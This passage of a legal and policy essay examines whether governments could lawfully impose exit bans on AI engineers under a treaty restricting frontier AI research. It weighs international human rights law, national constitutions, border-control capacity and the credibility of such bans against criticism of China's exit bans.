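An exit ban on a person suspected or convicted of breaking the treaty has a firmer basis. Pending proceedings can justify such a ban, and the French ban on would-be foreign fighters shows how to limit one by requiring specific evidence, short terms and quick access to a judge. But the engineer as described faces no charge, and accepting a job abroad is not an offence unless her country has made the work a crime. So a government that wants to use this kind of ban needs a control on work abroad anyway.

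Suppose that the country has such a law, and that investigators find messages in which the engineer agrees to carry out a prohibited training run. A judge could reasonably stop her from leaving for a few months while prosecutors decided whether to charge her, but would first have to consider whether a financial guarantee would be enough. If a court convicted and imprisoned her, a travel ban after her release would need new evidence that she was still dangerous, and a conviction for failing to file a report would be poor evidence of that.

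The offence must also be defined precisely, or almost anyone in the field could become a suspect. According to Reason, which opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research. If prosecutors took that view, they could suspect much of the staff of every leading AI company, and an exit ban on suspects would in effect cover the whole profession.

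The last measure is an open exit ban on everyone in a listed class of experts, which could be very large. Scher and colleagues estimate attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. A general ban would almost certainly fail the Article 12 test, because even holding state secrets is not enough to justify an exit ban, and the engineer holds none.

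*Peltonen*, the Finnish military service case, would not justify an exit ban on an AI engineer. Peltonen could have ended the restriction by doing his service, but an engineer cannot unlearn how to train a model. Nor could the government have employers hold engineers' passports instead, because the Human Rights Committee says that states must also protect freedom of movement against private interference.

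If fewer than 150 AI experts matter, a general ban would be easier to enforce but less necessary, because officials have time to look at each person. Supporters of a ban might object that an expert could leave before officials had examined the evidence, but that is less likely with so few people to review. If tens of thousands matter, a general ban would restrict a huge number of people who will never do anything wrong.

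### Why a new treaty would not cancel the Covenant

Even if the AI treaty explicitly required a general exit ban, members that belonged to the Covenant would still have to obey Article 12. They could not withdraw from the Covenant on their own, because it has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried in August 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. Later that year the Human Rights Committee explained that the drafters had deliberately omitted such a clause, and that the rights belong to the people living in a country, whatever its government later decides.

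Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a newer treaty prevails over a conflicting older one if every party to the older treaty joins the newer one. The Covenant's parties are unlikely to all join an AI treaty.

If only some Covenant parties join the AI treaty, the answer depends on which two states are involved. Suppose France, Japan and Brazil all belong to the Covenant, but only France and Japan join the AI treaty. The newer treaty would prevail between France and Japan, and the Covenant would prevail between France and Brazil. That arrangement works for tariffs, because France can charge Japan one rate and Brazil another. But France cannot both keep the engineer at home, as it would owe Japan, and let her leave, as it would owe Brazil.

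The Vienna Convention also prohibits a group of a treaty's members from changing the treaty among themselves if the change would affect the other members' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. An agreement to suspend the right to leave for a whole profession would be hard to fit within those limits.

In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not make a later agreement that conflicts with its obligations under the European Convention and then use that agreement to excuse breaching them. British forces in Iraq had handed over two men accused of murdering British soldiers, although the men could face the death penalty. The threat of execution is far graver than an exit ban, but the Court stated the principle in general terms.

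A European government could withdraw from the European Convention on Human Rights with six months' notice, but it would also be giving up the Convention's other protections, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would still bind it. The European Court of Human Rights lists equivalent provisions on movement in the American Convention on Human Rights, the African Charter and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Many states would therefore have to deal with more than one conflict between a treaty requiring exit bans and their human rights obligations.

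Vague wording in an AI treaty would probably not conflict with the right to leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, forbids "facilitating collaboration" on prohibited research, and a government might argue that letting an engineer leave would count. But the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of other rules that bind the parties. A court could therefore reconcile the clause with the right to leave by reading it to cover active help, such as paying for the engineer's move, but not a failure to stop her.

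The treaty could still help a government justify an exit ban under Article 12. An agreement among many states would be evidence that they took the danger seriously, and a precise list of prohibited work would make national laws easier to draft. The government would still have to show that it was necessary to stop the particular engineer from leaving.

### A Security Council order

A binding order from the UN Security Council, however, would rank above other treaties, including the Covenant, under Article 103 of the UN Charter. An order from an AI treaty's own governing body would not, even if the same powerful states sat on it. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Security Council among the steps members should try before using force, but a single veto could block a resolution.

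As with Resolution 2178 on foreign fighters, a government could not easily use Article 103 of the UN Charter to defend exit bans that a Security Council resolution did not expressly order. If the resolution did expressly order them, the government would have a strong defence against a claim that it had violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though it would still have to apply any exemptions the resolution allowed.

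Article 103 does not settle what national or EU courts may do. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice reviewed an EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's al-Qaeda list. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or given him a proper hearing. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. An engineer who challenged an EU exit ban could rely on the same distinction.

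### Derogation in an AI emergency

A government could instead try to derogate from Article 12, but it would have to avoid certain forms of discrimination and show that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. In a 1969 case about Greece's military government, the European Commission of Human Rights set a demanding standard for such an emergency. The emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation and threaten the organized life of the community, and ordinary restrictions must be plainly inadequate.

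If its critics are right, superintelligence could be a grave enough threat to meet the requirement of gravity. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. This result is a serious warning, but it does not show that the danger is imminent.

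A government can face a legally recognized emergency before a disaster happens. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court accepted that Britain had faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain. It still ruled against the British measure because it allowed detention without trial for foreign suspects but not for British citizens who posed a similar threat. A court could likewise accept that AI had created an emergency but reject a badly designed exit ban.

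The case for an exit ban would be strongest if the threat were immediate. Suppose intelligence agencies had good evidence that a project in the non-party state was a few months from building a superintelligent system and needed someone with the engineer's experience. A short ban on her departure might be strictly required. Banning thousands of other experts from leaving would not be strictly required unless the evidence also connected them to the project.

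Derogation would be a poor legal basis for a permanent system. If the treaty worked, dangerous projects would become rarer, and the government would find it harder each year to argue that the threat was imminent.

### Limits in national constitutions

A national court might block an exit ban even if international law allowed it. The leading American case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert killed her husband, an air force sergeant, at a base in England, and a military court convicted her without a jury. The government relied partly on an agreement with Britain that let American military courts try such cases. The Supreme Court ruled for Covert. Four of the justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits, and the Court has since treated this as settled law.

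If the engineer were American, an AI treaty would therefore not remove the due process protection that *Kent* and *Aptheker* gave her right to travel, though it might give Congress a better security argument for restricting her travel. Courts would also look for clear authority for an exit ban. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a romantic rival's door and mailbox. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. The Court would probably be just as reluctant to find an exit ban in a general instruction to prevent prohibited AI research.

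Canada protects the right more explicitly. Section 6 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives every citizen the right to leave the country. The government may impose only reasonable limits that it can justify in a free and democratic society, and courts ask, among other things, whether a limit restricts the right as little as reasonably possible. Canadian legislatures can override some Charter rights for five years at a time, but not those in section 6.

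Canadian courts have still accepted restrictions on individuals. In 2009 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the rule a minister had used to refuse Fateh Kamel a passport on national security grounds. A French court had convicted Kamel of terrorism offences that involved forged passports. The engineer has no such record, so Kamel's case would help the government only if officials had strong evidence about her plans.

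EU citizens have a right to leave one member state for another. A government may restrict it on security grounds only if the person's own conduct poses a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. EU law expressly rejects general prevention as a reason, and a past conviction is not enough. *Gaydarov* (2011) concerned a Bulgarian whose government had barred him from leaving after a Serbian court convicted him of drug trafficking. The Court of Justice required an assessment of the danger he still posed and effective court review. An exit ban on everyone on a list of AI experts would fail this test because it would not be based on each person's conduct. A member state could not avoid these rules by signing a new treaty with the United States and China.

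EU free movement law does not cover a direct flight from Paris to a non-party state outside the Union. France could try to block only those flights, subject to its constitution, the Covenant and Protocol No. 4. But the engineer could take a train to Brussels and fly from there. To prevent this, Belgium and the other member states would need similar bans, or France would have to stop her from going to Belgium, a restriction that would have to meet the stricter EU test.

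Negotiators could avoid some of these conflicts by making any duty to restrict travel subject to each member's constitution, as the UN's 1961 drug convention does for its criminal penalties. More countries could then lawfully join the treaty, but their obligations would differ in practice. A Canadian engineer might be free to leave unless a court had evidence against her, while a Chinese engineer with the same skills might need permission to attend a conference abroad.

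## Whether exit bans by democracies would be credible

If a democracy found a lawful way to stop some AI experts from leaving, it would still have to convince its treaty partners that it would enforce the bans. It would also have to persuade other governments, and its own citizens, that its bans differed from the Soviet and Chinese ones it had condemned. These aims often conflict, because allowing courts to lift bans makes the bans easier to accept but less certain to hold.

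### Departure checks

Most democracies check people much less closely when they leave than when they arrive. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), American ports generally have no secure area for inspecting departing travellers, and officers do not normally stand at the gates. The agency relies on passenger lists that airlines send in advance, and it can send a team to the gate if a name causes concern.

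That is enough to catch an engineer who books a flight under her own name, but not one who drives to Canada or walks into Mexico. The agency gets no list of people who leave by car or on foot. Canada tells the United States who has entered by land, but only after the engineer has crossed the border.

Since 26 December 2025, a rule has let the agency photograph any foreigner who leaves the country. The agency expects to need three to five years to cover commercial airports and seaports, and it is still working out what to do about cars at land borders. Citizens can refuse the photograph, so the system will be least useful against American engineers, whom a treaty partner would probably worry about most.

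The United Kingdom abandoned routine departure controls between 1994 and 1998 and introduced exit checks in 2015, according to *An inspection of exit checks*. Jon Simmons, who had just retired as head of the Home Office's immigration statistics, described the limits of these checks to a House of Lords committee in February 2026 (Justice and Home Affairs Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). The records miss people who leave through Ireland, and the Home Office had published no exit statistics since 2020. When asked why he had called complying with visas a matter for individuals, Simmons said that "we are not North Korea". The minister Mike Tapp told Parliament that the Home Office does not use its analysis of these records to monitor British citizens' departures (*Borders* (2025)).

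British officials had problems when they used travel records on a large scale. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, searched them for parents who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that only 38 per cent of the cases were ineligible. The records show who intended to travel, so they can include people who cancelled. HMRC also flagged people who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the Irish land border.

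Stopping one named person at Heathrow is much easier than tracking thousands of families. But a ban on a whole class of experts would need reliable records as well as border guards, since partners would want to know how many of them had left.

The Schengen area, where 29 European countries have largely abolished checks at their shared borders, has had a fully operational Entry/Exit System since 10 April 2026. The system records only non-EU nationals on short stays, according to the Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works*. It therefore doesn't record a French engineer who flies from Paris to Dubai. But border guards check EU citizens against police databases when they leave the area, so they could stop her if her name were in one.

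Democracies could probably stop most people on a short list from leaving, at least at airports, but they would find it much harder to prove to a suspicious partner that several thousand of their citizens had stayed.

Dual nationals make both tasks harder. American law requires citizens to leave on a US passport, but border officers treat a dual national who presents a Swiss passport as Swiss unless she shows evidence of US citizenship. A list of American passport numbers would miss her, though a search by name and date of birth or a comparison of photographs might find her. The *Supplementary submission* (2025) by the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, links some of HMRC's child benefit errors to dual nationals.

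### Where leading AI researchers come from

Many of the people an American ban would cover are not American. The figures below come from samples of researchers at NeurIPS, the AI conference, and use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives most of the figures for 2019 and 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* adds one for 2022, and The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* gives the figures for 2025. Because the samples differ, small changes mean little.

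| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers: began in China | 29% | Nearly half | 51% |
| All researchers: began in the United States | 20% | No figure | 12% |
| All researchers: work at US institutions | 59% | 42% | No figure |
| All researchers: work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | No figure |
| Those at US institutions: first degree from China | 27% | 38% | About 35% |

China's share of the work has kept growing. Mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the contributions from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, another leading conference, in April 2026, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

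Some researchers with Chinese degrees have since become American citizens, so the table overstates the number of foreigners. But in 2019 only 31 per cent of the researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, so it is safe to assume that a large minority still hold foreign passports.

How much this matters depends on who joins the treaty. If China stayed out, an American ban would keep many Chinese citizens from their own country, and Beijing could demand their return or retaliate against Americans in China. Several dozen Americans were already under Chinese exit bans in July 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China Bars US Citizen, a Commerce Department Employee, From Leaving*. The United States let Qian Xuesen go during a dispute of this kind, so treaty partners could reasonably doubt that a new ban would survive similar bargaining.

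If China joined the treaty, a Chinese engineer who went home would still be in a country bound by it. The difficulty would then mainly be with citizens of countries that had stayed out. India could be the most important of these, since 11 per cent of the 2019 researchers at US institutions took their first degree there.

### Courts and remote work

A judge could suspend a ban before it stopped anyone. On 14 September 2026 an American federal court postponed a Homeland Security rule on foreigners' permitted length of stay before it took effect, according to *New exit-entry administration procedures effective Sept. 15*, a news page from the law firm BAL. In 2017 a judge in Seattle blocked President Trump's first ban on travellers from seven countries a week after he signed it.

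Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. The other parties could therefore hold the United States responsible for every engineer who left while a court had suspended the ban. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a substitute, such as requiring engineers to give notice of travel and get a licence to work abroad. Eliminating the risk would require ending judicial review of the ban, which would make it much harder to tell apart from China's.

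Even a perfectly enforced exit ban would not show that experts had stopped helping foreign projects, because they could work remotely. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital development minister, said that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country and that some 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies. An engineer barred from leaving the United States could likewise work for a foreign company from home. Treaty partners would probably learn more from data centres' records of who ran which training job than from airport records.

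### Western criticism of Chinese exit bans

In July 2025, after China stopped an American government employee from leaving, the US State Department complained of "arbitrary exit bans" that often lacked a clear process. China's foreign ministry replied that the country handled entry and exit "in accordance with the law", as Fox News' *China denies wrongdoing preventing dozens of Americans from leaving* reported.

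The State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026), issued on 4 September, is more specific. It objects that people may learn of a ban only when they try to leave and may have no way to challenge it in court. It also criticizes China's uses of the bans, which include forcing people to take part in investigations, settling civil disputes in favour of Chinese citizens, pressing relatives abroad to return, and gaining leverage over foreign governments. Some of those banned from leaving are American children.

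The European Union's objections to China's exit bans have focused on people who criticize the Chinese government. *Statement of the EU Delegation in China* (2025) lists exit bans alongside house arrest and torture as things that people who speak out face. Amnesty International asked the EU for stronger, coordinated public action in its letter *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026). Independent UN experts have similarly criticized Egypt for barring released human rights defenders from travelling (*UN experts call on Egypt to lift restrictions* (2026)).

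None of these official statements concerns AI researchers, and none rejects every exit ban. A democracy could impose a narrow ban without contradicting them if it gave reasons, allowed a prompt challenge in court, left relatives alone and never traded a person's release for a concession. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) would be harder to answer. It criticizes Order No. 841, China's new border regulation, for giving administrators more discretion to bar people arbitrarily, and that criticism would apply equally to a Western law that let officials stop anyone whose skills they considered dangerous from leaving.

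A democracy could not make its exit ban credible just by calling it lawful, because China says the same of its own bans. Citing safety would not be enough either, since China's commerce ministry has said that its proposed AI export controls are partly meant to prevent misuse. Beijing could also point out that the United States kept its own exit controls on foreigners while punishing the Soviet Union for its exit controls.

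A better way to show good faith would be to let experts move freely to any country that had joined the treaty, including a rival. If the aim is to prevent prohibited training, an American engineer who moves to Shanghai is no great danger once China enforces the same rules. If Washington still stopped her, it would seem to want to keep her for American companies. Other governments might believe the United States was acting in good faith if it allowed free movement among members, because it would risk losing experts to its rivals.

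### Leaving before a ban starts

Democracies debate laws in public, so experts would have months or years of warning before a ban. Even China published Order No. 841 more than six weeks before it took effect, and the report *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* found that both foreign businesses and citizens were alarmed.

East Germany is the clearest example of people hurrying to leave before a border closes. About 200,000 people left in 1960, or fewer than 17,000 a month. In July 1961, when people feared that the government would close the route out through Berlin, about 30,000 left. The government closed the border overnight on 13 August, without warning, which prevented a final rush. A democracy could hardly do the same, because its law would have to be public.

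AI researchers have been slow to leave the United States under milder pressure. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. They then faced visa delays, pandemic travel restrictions and suspicion of espionage. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, evidently because of their jobs and families, and only ten had gone to Chinese ones.

But someone who expects a ban may lose the chance to leave by waiting, whereas someone who dislikes the political climate can wait to see whether it improves. The people most eager to build what the treaty forbids would have the strongest reason to leave early, so the ban would mostly hold people who had never planned to help a foreign project.

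People who have not yet arrived can respond more easily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who stayed in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. Better jobs in China explain part of that increase, and American visa policy probably explains part of the fall in arrivals. Neither figure measures fear of an exit ban, but they do suggest that students choose between countries more freely than professors do. A student from Mumbai might well avoid a doctorate in a country that could later refuse to let her go home.

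Fear of not being let back in can also keep people from leaving a country. Many Chinese researchers in the United States are wary of travelling for this reason, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

There is less evidence that students would avoid the field itself. The Soviet physicist Mark Azbel avoided military work, but he was choosing between jobs in physics. A student who feared an exit ban on people who train frontier models could similarly choose to study medical imaging. If the treaty is meant to slow frontier research, its supporters might welcome that choice. They would be less pleased if students also avoided AI safety research, which requires many of the same skills.

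Supporters of a ban can reply that early departure matters only if engineers have somewhere to go. If nearly every country with advanced chips had joined, an engineer who left early would find few employers able to use her skills. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for the ban, because an engineer who left later would have the same problem. A ban would be most useful when several well-equipped countries had stayed out, which is also when early departure would be easiest.

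### What could make the bans more credible

Publishing the criteria for an exit ban does little for its credibility if they are vague. China published Order No. 841, and Human Rights Watch still condemned it the day after it took effect. Precise criteria, such as recent responsibility for training runs above a stated size, would let experts know whether the ban covered them and let partners check whether a government had left anyone out. Experts could also use the criteria to see which jobs to avoid before the ban began.

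Sunset dates have a mixed record. The US Congress let a surveillance power in the Patriot Act lapse in March 2020, but France declared a state of emergency in November 2015, extended it six times, and then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. A limit on the total time each person can be banned from leaving, as in the French law on would-be foreign fighters, is more convincing than an expiry date that officials can keep extending, as they have for Mordechai Vanunu in Israel. Treaty partners might object that the person's skills would still be dangerous when the ban ended.

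The best evidence on whether pay could keep technologists from leaving comes from Russian weapons scientists after the Cold War. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and the grants paid for peaceful research rather than for staying at home. AI engineers are also paid far more. Paying 150 people $10 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion annually, which rich governments could afford, but they could not pay that much to thousands. Pay would make a ban fairer but would not make it lawful, and Russia's argument failed when it cited Sergey Soltysyak's higher salary to defend its ban on him.

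**Independent review.** Court review ended one French exit ban for lack of evidence but has changed little for Vanunu. The British child benefit case suggests that auditors should look at the whole system as well as individual decisions. In its pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. It dropped that check in the full programme, largely because it was short of experienced staff. After the errors came to light, HMRC restored the check, gave parents a month to reply before stopping payments, and at first limited new cases to 50 a week. An exit-ban agency could copy the checks and the limit on cases, but it could not give a month's warning because the person might leave.

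**Reporting to partners.** Outside monitoring can make a state enforce a ban more strictly, as Switzerland did with Youssef Nada after UN monitors complained. But Nada was innocent, and the pressure made his treatment worse, so partners would need to hear about wrongful bans as well as escapes. Governments should also be careful about sharing names, because a list of the 150 engineers Washington most wants to keep would be very useful to a foreign recruiter. Reporting totals and letting inspectors examine a sample of anonymized files would give partners some assurance without revealing names.
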